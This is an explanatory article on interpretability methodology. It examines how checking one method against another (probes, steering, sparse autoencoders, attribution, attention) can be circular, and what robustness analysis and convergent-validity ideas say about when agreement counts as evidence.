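# Circularity in validating interpretability methods against one another

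## What does it mean to check one interpretability method against another?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Most interpretability methods return an answer whether or not it is right, so researchers need a way to check the result. Very often the only available check is a second interpretability method, or a person's idea of what the explanation should look like. *Order in the Court* (2021), a study of how often explanation methods disagree, introduced the term "agreement as evaluation" for scoring an explanation method by how closely its output matches that of a reference method, which the researcher treats as correct. But the reference usually needs checking too, and sometimes the reasons for trusting it depend on the method being tested.

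### The methods, on one film review

Suppose a language model receives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" and has to complete the line "Review Sentiment:" with "Positive" or "Negative". It answers "Positive". The model processes the text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The activations differ from review to review. The model's weights, which were fixed by training, determine how each layer's activations are calculated from those of the previous layer.

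An attribution method gives each input word, or each internal component, a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method, occlusion, deletes "superb", leaves the other words alone, and records how far the probability of "Positive" falls. Gradient methods compute how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Two other methods are very common in this literature. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the review, and SHAP divides the prediction among the words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

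A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on many reviews with known labels, collects the activations $h$ from one layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. In steering, the researcher instead adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, giving $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$, and checks whether the model's answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

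Probes need labels; a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $z$ lists how strongly each unit fires. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original and the second keeps most units silent. The hope is that each unit has one meaning, perhaps "praise for an actor", which researchers then guess from the texts that make the unit fire most.

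In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and on "This movie was terrible", copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this across many components and connections can yield a circuit, a small part of the model's computation graph that supposedly accounts for a given behaviour. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) traces a circuit for short film reviews in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit has nine attention heads, which move information between word positions. Some copy the sentiment of the adjective and the verb onto the neutral word "movie", and later heads draw on all three positions when the model picks its final word.

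### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the explanation they would have given. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers for conflating the two and argued that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately.

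An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. If it were attached to a sentiment model, it might produce "positive, because the reviewer praises the acting". This sounds right because the generator learned from explanations that sound right, but its training doesn't tie its output to the sentiment model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the prediction. That may be the worst possible case for the judge.

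Conversely, a faithful explanation can look wrong to people. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to 65.7% accuracy on multiple-choice reading comprehension, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question almost no weight, and nearly any human reader would call that explanation wrong.

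### Why there is no answer key

A sentiment classifier's answers can be checked against the human labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. No such labels exist for why the classifier answered "Positive", and more effort from annotators would not produce them.

The weights and the arithmetic that uses them describe the model exactly, and anyone can rerun that arithmetic on the review and get the same output. But even the smallest models in the families that Tigges and colleagues studied have about 85 million weights, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. A summary short enough to read has to leave things out, so someone needs to check whether it left out the right things. A person who could check the summary against the weights would already understand the model and would not need the summary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude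 from this that people cannot judge faithfulness. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call the evaluation of correctness "fundamentally ill-posed" for much the same reason.

Checking whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs is easy, since outputs can be observed directly, but it is a weaker test than it looks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) objects that an explanation can reproduce the output without reflecting the process behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two networks can also give identical answers by different computations, one using features that hold up on new data and the other using brittle shortcuts.

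Researchers have not reached a final explanation even of small networks trained on clean mathematical tasks. Barez and colleagues recount how Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 explained the algorithm that networks learn for group operations, which generalize addition. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and proposed a broader one that includes them. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of this kind have an objective ground truth.

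Practitioners regularly face conflicting explanations without a known correct one to check them against. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants reported encountering contradictory explanations in their daily work. In the paper's online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

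### What serves as the reference

Researchers who need to score an interpretability method usually use a probe, human judgment or another explanation method as the standard. None of these measures faithfulness directly.

A natural way to check an SAE unit labelled "positive review" is to see whether it fires on the same reviews that a sentiment probe scores as positive. This measures how much the unit agrees with a classifier trained on human labels. The probe can reach high accuracy by detecting something that only correlates with sentiment. Even a perfect probe shows only that a layer contains information about sentiment, which later layers may not use.

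To check explanations against human judgment, researchers either ask people to rate them or compare them with existing annotations. The Treebank also has tags for single words, from very negative to very positive, and many papers measure the plausibility of attributions by how well they match those tags. Ju and colleagues still give the match some weight because occlusion doesn't use the tags, so any resemblance between its scores and the tags must come from the model. But a mismatch isn't evidence against an attribution method, because the model may have reached its answer in a way no person would.

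When the reference is another explanation method, the score measures how similar two outputs are. A catalogue of evaluation techniques from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, shows that such comparisons are common. SHAP is often the reference because of its theoretical grounding, and work on images often uses occlusion. Other papers instead compare several methods with each other and take high agreement as a sign that the methods are converging on a reliable explanation. The catalogue also cites a caution from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that such comparisons may pass on biases the methods share.

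### Three forms of circularity

A check is circular when the reasons for trusting the reference already depend on what is being tested. This can happen in at least three ways, which weaken the check to different degrees.

The plainest is mutual checking, where A vouches for B and B vouches for A. Probes and steering come close to it. Barez and colleagues note that a probe's weight vector can serve as a steering direction, and also that steering can test whether a probe found something the model uses. There is nothing wrong with this as long as an independent observation sits in between: the researcher steers, and the model's verdict on the review flips or stays put. The circle closes when that observation drops out. Suppose the researcher adds $\alpha w$ to the activations and then confirms the effect with the same probe. The new reading is

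$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) = w \cdot h + \alpha \|w\|^2,$$

which exceeds the old one for every positive $\alpha$ and every nonzero $w$, including a $w$ drawn at random. The check could not have failed. Real studies are rarely this crude, but the same question applies to them: what, apart from the probe, shows that the steered quantity was sentiment? A changed verdict helps. It does not settle the matter, because steering can alter several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

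In a second form, neither method relies on the other, but both rely on the same unchecked assumption. A common one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Linear probes, most steering methods and SAEs all rely on it. Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction with five methods, including a probe, the difference between average activations, and a clustering algorithm. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of the resulting directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with each of them. They took this as a sign that all five approximate one underlying direction.

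The agreement is some evidence, since the five methods could have found five different directions. But it cannot show that sentiment is a single direction, because each method returns a single direction whatever the model is doing. All five also used the same adjectives in the same template sentence, so any other consistent difference between the positive and negative adjectives would have influenced them all in the same way. The circularity is therefore partial. The comparison cannot test the assumption the methods share, but it may still provide evidence for the rest of the result, depending on how likely the methods are to make the same errors. Tigges and colleagues did not rely on the agreement alone and also tested the directions by intervention on real reviews.

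In the third form, which needs only one interpretability method, the researcher grades the method by the quantity it was built to optimise. Zhou and Shah prove that this happens with one popular metric, the rank correlation between a method's attribution scores and the changes in the prediction when each word is deleted in turn. Occlusion's scores are those changes, so its correlation is 1.0 by definition. If a researcher takes any method's output as the reference and scores every explanation by its closeness to that reference, that method comes first. SAE evaluations can be read the same way when researchers train SAEs to reconstruct activations and then report reconstruction error as a mark of quality.

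The sentiment study contains a milder example. One of the five methods, distributed alignment search, learns its direction by maximising the change in the model's answer under patching. Tigges and colleagues then used patching to score all five directions in the larger model Pythia-1.4b. On template reviews, the optimised direction shifted the gap between the two possible answers by 109.8%, compared with 62.7% to 73.9% for the others. That is roughly what one would expect from a method trained on that measure. Its lead on Treebank sentences is better evidence, because they were not used in the training. It flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of those cases, while none of the other four exceeded 17.4%. The order changed on a different kind of test in GPT-2 small, where GPT-4 judged whether the words at each direction's extremes were really positive or negative. The probe led that test, 89%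 to 86%.

Zhou and Shah argue that if a metric captures what makes an explanation good, we can search directly for the explanation that maximises it. They did this for a sentiment classifier, using a metric that combines how much the prediction changes when important words are removed and how well it survives when only those words remain. Their search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods. Any competent search would score highly on the metric it optimises, so evidence that the explanations are good has to come from other tests. The search also did well on average on other metrics and was competitive on tests with known answers, so optimising a metric need not produce a bad explanation.

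### Circles and regresses

Many weak checks are not circular. If method A is validated against B, B against C and C against D, and none of these depends on A, the researcher faces a regress, in which each reference needs a further reference. One observation that doesn't depend on A is enough to break a circle, but ending a regress requires a reference that researchers can trust without checking it against another interpretability method.

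*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls the regress the "Challenge of Unverifiability". Nobody can verify the explanation, so nobody can verify a score computed from it either. Researchers can still test whether the score is consistent, meaning that it comes out about the same under the same conditions. This test is useful, but a consistent score can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can always read three kilograms too high.

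Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered this regress in practice in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They had an AI agent describe the parts of circuits that human researchers had already analysed, and a second AI model judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. One attention head in the model Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues examined the head directly on 150 stretches of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

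That result counts against the published label only if attention weights are a good guide to what a head does, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that these weights correlate weakly with causal importance. Measuring causal importance requires interventions, which rely on their own assumptions. The comparison is also partly circular because the agent worked with attention patterns and activation patching, the same kinds of tool that the human analysts had used. Where its descriptions matched theirs, part of the match may have come from the tools.

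## When is agreement between two methods evidence that both are right?

When two methods agree on a yes-or-no question, either both are right or both are wrong, so how much confidence the agreement deserves depends on how often they are wrong together. In simple cases, working this out takes only arithmetic. The harder cases have long been studied outside machine learning, because psychologists measuring personality and biologists modeling populations also had to check one imperfect method against another.

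### Two verdicts on one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a sentiment model uses the length of a review, and runs two methods that each return "used" or "not used". Each method returns "used" with probability 0.8 if the model does use length, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The researcher's prior probability that the model uses length is 0.5.

A verdict's weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict if the model uses the feature divided by its probability if the model does not. For a single "used" verdict, the ratio is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73.

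Now the second method also returns "used". If its errors are independent of the first method's, the two ratios multiply:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 7.1,$$

and the probability rises to 0.88. Suppose instead that the second method repeats the first method's verdict half the time and otherwise reaches its own. Then the ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8)}{0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3)} = \frac{0.72}{0.195} \approx 3.7,$$

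and the probability is 0.79. If the second method always repeats the first, the ratio is back to 2.7 and the probability to 0.73, so the second verdict adds nothing.

Real methods seldom copy one another outright, but a common flaw has a similar effect, and adding more methods does not cure it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the available methods rest on a false assumption that makes them return "used" whatever the model does. Otherwise they work independently, as before. The ratio for $n$ unanimous "used" verdicts is then

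$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8^n}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3^n}.$$

The ratio is 4.9 for two methods, peaks at 7.6 for four and falls to 3.0 for ten. Ten fully independent methods would give a ratio above 18,000. The ratio falls because a working method misses a used feature one time in five, so ten working methods would all find it only about 11% of the time. After enough unanimous verdicts, the shared flaw explains the agreement better than an unbroken run of successes does.

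### Scoring a method against an imperfect reference

Researchers also use agreement to score a method over many cases, with a reference method supplying the supposedly correct verdicts. Let $p$ be the share of cases the tested method gets right and $q$ the share the reference gets right. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is

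$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p(2q-1).$$

The second form shows that agreement rises with $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half. An imperfect reference can therefore still rank methods correctly, provided it is better than chance and the errors are independent. With a reference that is right 80% of the time, a method with 90% accuracy agrees with it in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of cases, and a method with 70% accuracy agrees in 62%, so agreement understates the accuracy of both methods but ranks them correctly.

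The ranking can reverse when errors overlap. Suppose a method is 70% accurate and repeats every error the reference makes. The two agree in the 70% of cases where both are right and the 20% where both are wrong. They disagree in the other 10%, where only the method is wrong. Agreement is therefore $70\% + 20\% = 90\%$, well above the more accurate method's 74%. Even a perfect method would agree with this reference only 80% of the time.

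Writing $w$ for the share of cases in which both are wrong, the rate of agreement with or without independence is

$$p + q - 1 + 2w.$$

With the reference fixed, one more percentage point of accuracy in the method raises agreement by one point if $w$ stays the same, while one more point of shared error raises it by two if $p$ stays the same. A method with independent errors cannot agree with a better-than-chance reference more often than the reference is right. If researchers knew that a reference was right 80% of the time, they could infer shared errors from 90% agreement. Usually they don't know $q$, because they don't have the correct answers to check the reference against.

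Agreement on a yes-or-no question is unusually weak evidence that two methods are right, because two wrong answers always match. If each method has to name the most important of a hundred attention heads, methods that err independently will seldom pick the same wrong head, so a match is much stronger evidence. Having more options doesn't help when the methods share a flaw, because they can then pick the same wrong head out of a hundred as easily as out of two.

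### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science call a result robust when different methods all lead to it. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, traces the idea to the population biologist Richard Levins. In 1966, Levins faced a problem much like the lack of known correct explanations in interpretability. Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, and no complete theory was available to show which of them mattered. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that we should treat the same problem with several models that simplify differently and trust the results they share.

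Weisberg's example is a set of models of predators and prey. The simplest one predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever in regular cycles. It also predicts that a pesticide that kills both species will leave more prey relative to predators. The regular cycles disappear when the model includes a limit on how many prey the habitat can support. The pesticide prediction still holds with that limit, and with a limit on how much a predator can eat. This suggests that it comes from something the models share rather than from any one simplification.

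Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and the senses. Robustness analysis in this broader form has four steps: compare several independent procedures, find what stays the same across them, determine how far and under what conditions it does so, and explain the cases where it does not. The approach is appealing because if each of $m$ procedures goes wrong with probability $p_0$, independently of the others, all of them go wrong together with probability $p_0^m$. For example, three such procedures that each fail one time in five all fail together less than one time in a hundred.

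Wimsatt also warned that researchers can easily assume that methods are independent when they are not, and gave an example from evolutionary biology. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which whole groups of organisms compete, implied that it would rarely matter in nature. The biologists who built them included some who were sympathetic to the idea and some who were sceptical. Michael Wade later bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could outweigh selection between individuals. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them. The linear representation hypothesis could similarly bias the interpretability methods that rely on it towards the same wrong answer.

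Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this worry into a general objection in 1993. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a shared implication is not evidence for itself just because the models share it. Weisberg concedes that robustness analysis does not confirm the shared result by itself. In his account, it identifies a conditional claim of the form "if a system has this structure, it will behave in this way", and researchers still need other evidence that the real system has the structure.

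Interpretability methods have an advantage over Levins's models because they measure an actual network. But measurements can also agree and be wrong. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, recount how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and after several chemical treatments. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artifact of how researchers had prepared the samples, a step the observations had in common.

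Methods that share a step can still agree on the right conclusion. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues had six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that transformed one type of bacterium into another, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its response to enzymes. The conclusion was right, although critics fairly objected that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein.

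Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods have nothing in common, and they do not require it. A shared assumption is dangerous if it could well be wrong, but harmless if it is nearly certain, as wave optics is for microscopes. They also show that methods with different machinery can still lack the kind of independence the arithmetic needs. In an invented murder case, 60% of the suspects from La Jolla are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the same percentages have type A blood. A blond hair or a drop of type A blood at the scene would each, on its own, make it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together make it less likely. This happens because of how the traits are distributed among the suspects, even though the hair and blood tests share no equipment or theory.

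Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that we should judge a further method by whether it can rule out a rival explanation, not by whether it is independent of the earlier methods. It adds support when the hypothesis would lead us to expect agreement and a remaining rival would lead us to expect disagreement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. If a vital force moved them, it might well move other kinds of pollen too, so experiments on different pollens were far from independent. Brown then suspended powdered minerals in water, and they jiggled as well. This experiment resembled the earlier ones in nearly every respect, but it could rule out a vital force, which would not be expected to move minerals.

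Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for cases like Brown's but doubts that it applies to most agreement among idealised models. Brownian motion happens in the real liquid, so a fact about the liquid can explain it. But the fact that a real intervention would end an epidemic can explain why several simulations predict this only if the simulations are good enough to detect that fact. Interpretability falls between these two cases, because activation patching measures the network itself, while LIME fits a simpler model and reads the explanation off that. If two such simpler models agree, the cause may be the network or a simplification they share.

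The more confidence one wants from agreement, the stricter the independence condition should be. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris argued that models cannot achieve the kind of probabilistic independence on which a well-known defence of robustness relied. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes this but holds that agreement can still raise confidence a little without it. High confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The example of the two verdicts illustrates both points. A second method that copied the first method half the time still raised the probability from 0.73 to 0.79. But with a 5% chance of a common flaw, the probability could not rise above 0.88, however many methods agreed.

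### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have no ground truth for honesty or courtesy, so they too validate one test by its correlation with another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that this is not enough. Different methods for measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), but measures of different traits should not agree too much (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one matrix.

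Part of a matrix from 1934 shows why this matters. Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey had schoolchildren rate one another's character and take a word-association test. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which indicate how consistent each measure's results are.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (.82) | | | |
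| Honesty, peers | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at .74, almost as highly as the reliabilities allow. But the two measures of courtesy, peer ratings and a word test, correlate at only .13, slightly less than the .14 between courtesy on the word test and honesty as rated by peers. The .74 is more likely to arise because children give classmates they like high ratings on everything than because courteous children are honest, as the .74 alone might suggest.

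Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Correlations between different measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero. They should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, a standard that few psychological tests met. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar whichever methods are used. When two traits correlate more strongly under one method than across methods, the excess is a sign of method variance, the part of a score that comes from the measuring procedure. In the paper's constructed example, two traits correlate at .51 when measured by the same method and at .22 when each is measured by a different one.

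In this framework, independence is a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows reliability, agreement between very different ones shows validity, and most comparisons fall in between. Even when two methods overlap, a researcher can check whether their results agree more when they measure the same trait than when they measure different traits.

The matrix would transfer easily to interpretability. Suppose a probe for sentiment and an SAE unit labelled "positive review" correlate at 0.6 over a thousand reviews, chosen so that length and sentiment are unrelated. If the probe also correlates at 0.6 with a unit labelled "long review", its agreement with the first unit doesn't support either label, since both methods may be picking up something general, such as the overall size of the activations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to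 fifty-six AI benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks for one ability rank models more alike than benchmarks for different abilities do.

Attribution methods show signs of method variance. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the words that five methods pick out as important, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two methods share divided by the number that either picks. Average overlap was highest within families of methods, at 0.31 for SHAP and LIME, which both alter the input, and 0.30 for two gradient methods. This pattern is a tendency at best, because overlap varies a good deal between cases. In one abstract about the nervous system, SHAP overlapped more with a gradient method (0.37) than with LIME (0.20).

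Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for low agreement: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The last may be common in interpretability, where "importance" has many definitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they share several choices, such as the baseline (the input that represents a feature's absence). Otherwise they compute different quantities, which need not match. Two methods used to check each other should therefore estimate the same quantity but be likely to make different errors.

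### Schuster and Boge's criteria

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) turn these ideas into formal criteria for explanation methods. Let the case $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ be two methods' explanations of it. A translation $\phi$ converts the second explanation into the format of the first, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. We write $d$ for the distance between two explanations and $d'$ for the distance between two cases. The thresholds, written here as Greek letters, depend on the context.

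Explanatory robustness (ER) concerns two or more methods and has two parts. For the same case, the methods should give nearly the same explanation:

$$d\big(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{(ER-1)}$$

For clearly different cases $z$ and $z^*$, one method's explanation of $z$ should be far from the other's explanation of $z^*$:

$$d'(z, z^*) > \gamma_1 \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z^*))\big) > \varepsilon_2 \qquad \text{(ER-2)}$$

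ER-2 brings in discriminant validity. Without it, two methods could satisfy ER-1 by highlighting the first word of every review.

Explanation method robustness (EMR) applies to each method separately, and Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish it before they compare methods. A method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently:

$$d'(z, z^*) < \gamma_2 \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z), X(z^*)\big) < \delta_1 \qquad \text{(EMR-1)}$$

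$$d'(z, z^*) > \gamma_3 \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z), X(z^*)\big) > \delta_2 \qquad \text{(EMR-2)}$$

All four conditions also have a global version for methods that explain a whole model. It replaces the cases with models $f$ and $f^*$, and $d'$ with a distance $D(f, f^*)$ between models. Nearly identical networks should then receive similar explanations, and very different networks should receive different ones. Because different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker form of ER-2 and EMR-2, which requires only that close explanations of distant cases or models be improbable.

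The conditions are partly redundant. If ER-1 holds for $z^*$ and the first method satisfies EMR-2, then by the triangle inequality $X(z)$ is at least $\delta_2 - \varepsilon_1$ away from the second method's explanation of $z^*$. This is ER-2 with a slightly lower threshold. Most of the testing for whether the methods distinguish $z$ from $z^*$ can therefore be done on each method separately, before comparing them.

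Existing methods often violate EMR-1 or EMR-2. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which a constant shift of the input left an image model's predictions unchanged but altered several kinds of saliency map (heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered), which violates EMR-1. They also cite a case from Cynthia Rudin in which two radically different predictions had very similar maps, which violates EMR-2. Most saliency maps in another study violated the global EMR-2 because they looked much the same for trained and untrained networks. A method that satisfies EMR-1 but not EMR-2 can be dangerous because it may give the same explanation before and after a tiny change to the input that flips the model's answer.

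### Is consistency the only means of raising trust?

Schuster and Boge call the consistency that these criteria provide "in general the only available means for increasing the trustworthiness of explanations", though they add that consistency does not ensure correctness. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because they acknowledge in their limitations section that researchers can also use benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. The claim is more plausible if it covers only ordinary networks, where nobody knows the correct explanation.

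Even there, a method can satisfy all four conditions without looking inside the model or depending on how it reached its answers. For example, a method could use a fixed dictionary to highlight the positive words in a review when the model answers "Positive" and the negative words when it answers "Negative". Small edits to a review would change the highlights only slightly, while different reviews or answers would usually get different highlights. A second method with a slightly different dictionary would agree with the first. For a global explanation, each method could list the words it highlights most often over a large set of reviews, and two models that answer differently would get different lists.

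Such a method passes the global test because Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the distance between models by their outputs, although they note that some comparisons may need to take the architecture into account. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, in 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets, SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for tree-based and linear models even when the models' predictions were identical. These models are close when measured by their outputs, so the global EMR-1 counts the different explanations against SHAP and LIME. But trees and linear models compute their answers differently, and a faithful explanation might well reflect that. To decide whether the methods failed, a researcher needs to know how different the models are inside, which is the kind of question that interpretability methods are supposed to answer.

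Some evidence suggests that more consistent explanations tend to be more accurate. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines sets of models that predict equally well and measures how similarly SHAP or LIME ranks the features across them. When the rankings agreed more, the explanations tended to match the process that generated the data more closely, and this correlation was stronger for SHAP than for LIME. However, the result concerns accuracy about the data rather than the model, and a model can predict well while relying on something other than the true causes. Detecting the correlation also required knowing the process that generated the data.

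Researchers can also test explanations against the model itself by deleting a word or replacing an activation and observing what happens to the output. The resulting output is an observation rather than another explanation that has to agree with the others, so it can contradict explanations that agree perfectly, even if it doesn't show how the original computation worked.

Knowing how a method works can also raise trust in it. Opinion on mesosomes shifted partly because of new ways of fixing bacteria. Stegenga and Menon cite the philosopher Robert Hudson's argument that the scientists gave more weight to one procedure they had reason to consider reliable than to the agreement of many. Schuster and Boge's conditions are most useful for rejecting methods. A method that gives the same explanation for opposite predictions has probably failed, whatever else is true of the model. Passing this test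 shows little, because a dictionary could pass it too.

### How to judge independence in practice

A researcher can begin by writing down how each method probes the model. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP usually all delete or replace words, so a model that behaves strangely on broken sentences can make all three misleading. A gradient method leaves the sentence intact, so if it agreed with them, broken sentences would be a less likely explanation for the agreement. This is the kind of elimination Schupbach has in mind, although gradients can fail for other reasons. Methods with different names may still be closely related. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME often agree about data on German loan applicants, and treats this as stronger evidence that an explanation is not an artifact of one technique. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so agreement between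 those two mainly confirms that the estimation worked.

The data used to fit the methods matter just as much. For instance, the five similar sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found all came from one list of adjectives. Refitting one of the five on other adjectives, in ordinary sentences and with labels from other annotators, would be an easy way to test whether the word list had produced the similarity. Campbell and Fiske gave similar advice for psychological tests. When the methods cannot be fully independent, they recommended varying the sources of data, the setting, the observers and the scoring.

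The most direct way to check whether two methods fail independently is to count how often both are wrong on cases with known answers. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 80% and independent errors should both be wrong in about 2% of cases, or 10 out of 500. If the better method fails only where the other one does, the count will be near 50. Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists can usually verify this kind of independence, and a count on test cases settles it only for cases that resemble them. But researchers with known answers do not have to assume independence, because they can measure the likelihood ratio for the pair directly. They divide the rate at which both methods return "used" for features the model uses by the rate at which both do so for features it ignores. If those rates are 72% and 19.5%, the likelihood ratio for two "used" verdicts is 3.7, whatever caused the errors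 to overlap.

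## Can one attribution method grade another?

The practice of scoring one attribution method by how well it agrees with another comes in large part from a dispute over attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more heavily than others. A model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction. The weights are positive, add up to one, and are easy to display as a heatmap over the text. By 2019, many papers offered them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights explain little, partly because they correlated poorly with two other attribution methods.

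### The dispute over attention

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a list of numbers $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word $t$. Attention gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of trained weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

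Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and they expected very different weights to produce a different prediction. To test the first expectation, they compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion applied to single words. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

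On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.38 to 0.40 with gradients and 0.33 to 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, neither average exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than with attention on every dataset but one. Their $\tau$ averaged over 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out scores.

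The second test was a search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste". With that weight moved to "was", the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to this second test in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The search had altered the weights separately for each review, without the rest of the model, which had learned to work with the original weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, they could still move the weights, but less far. They also gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the IMDb film reviews, this network's F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses,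 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original attention weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. Weights can be useful to a second network without being faithful to the first. But the score measures a network's performance rather than agreement with another explanation method, so the attention weights could have failed this test.

About the correlations, however, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that they found the experiments "convincing", and they left that part of the argument alone.

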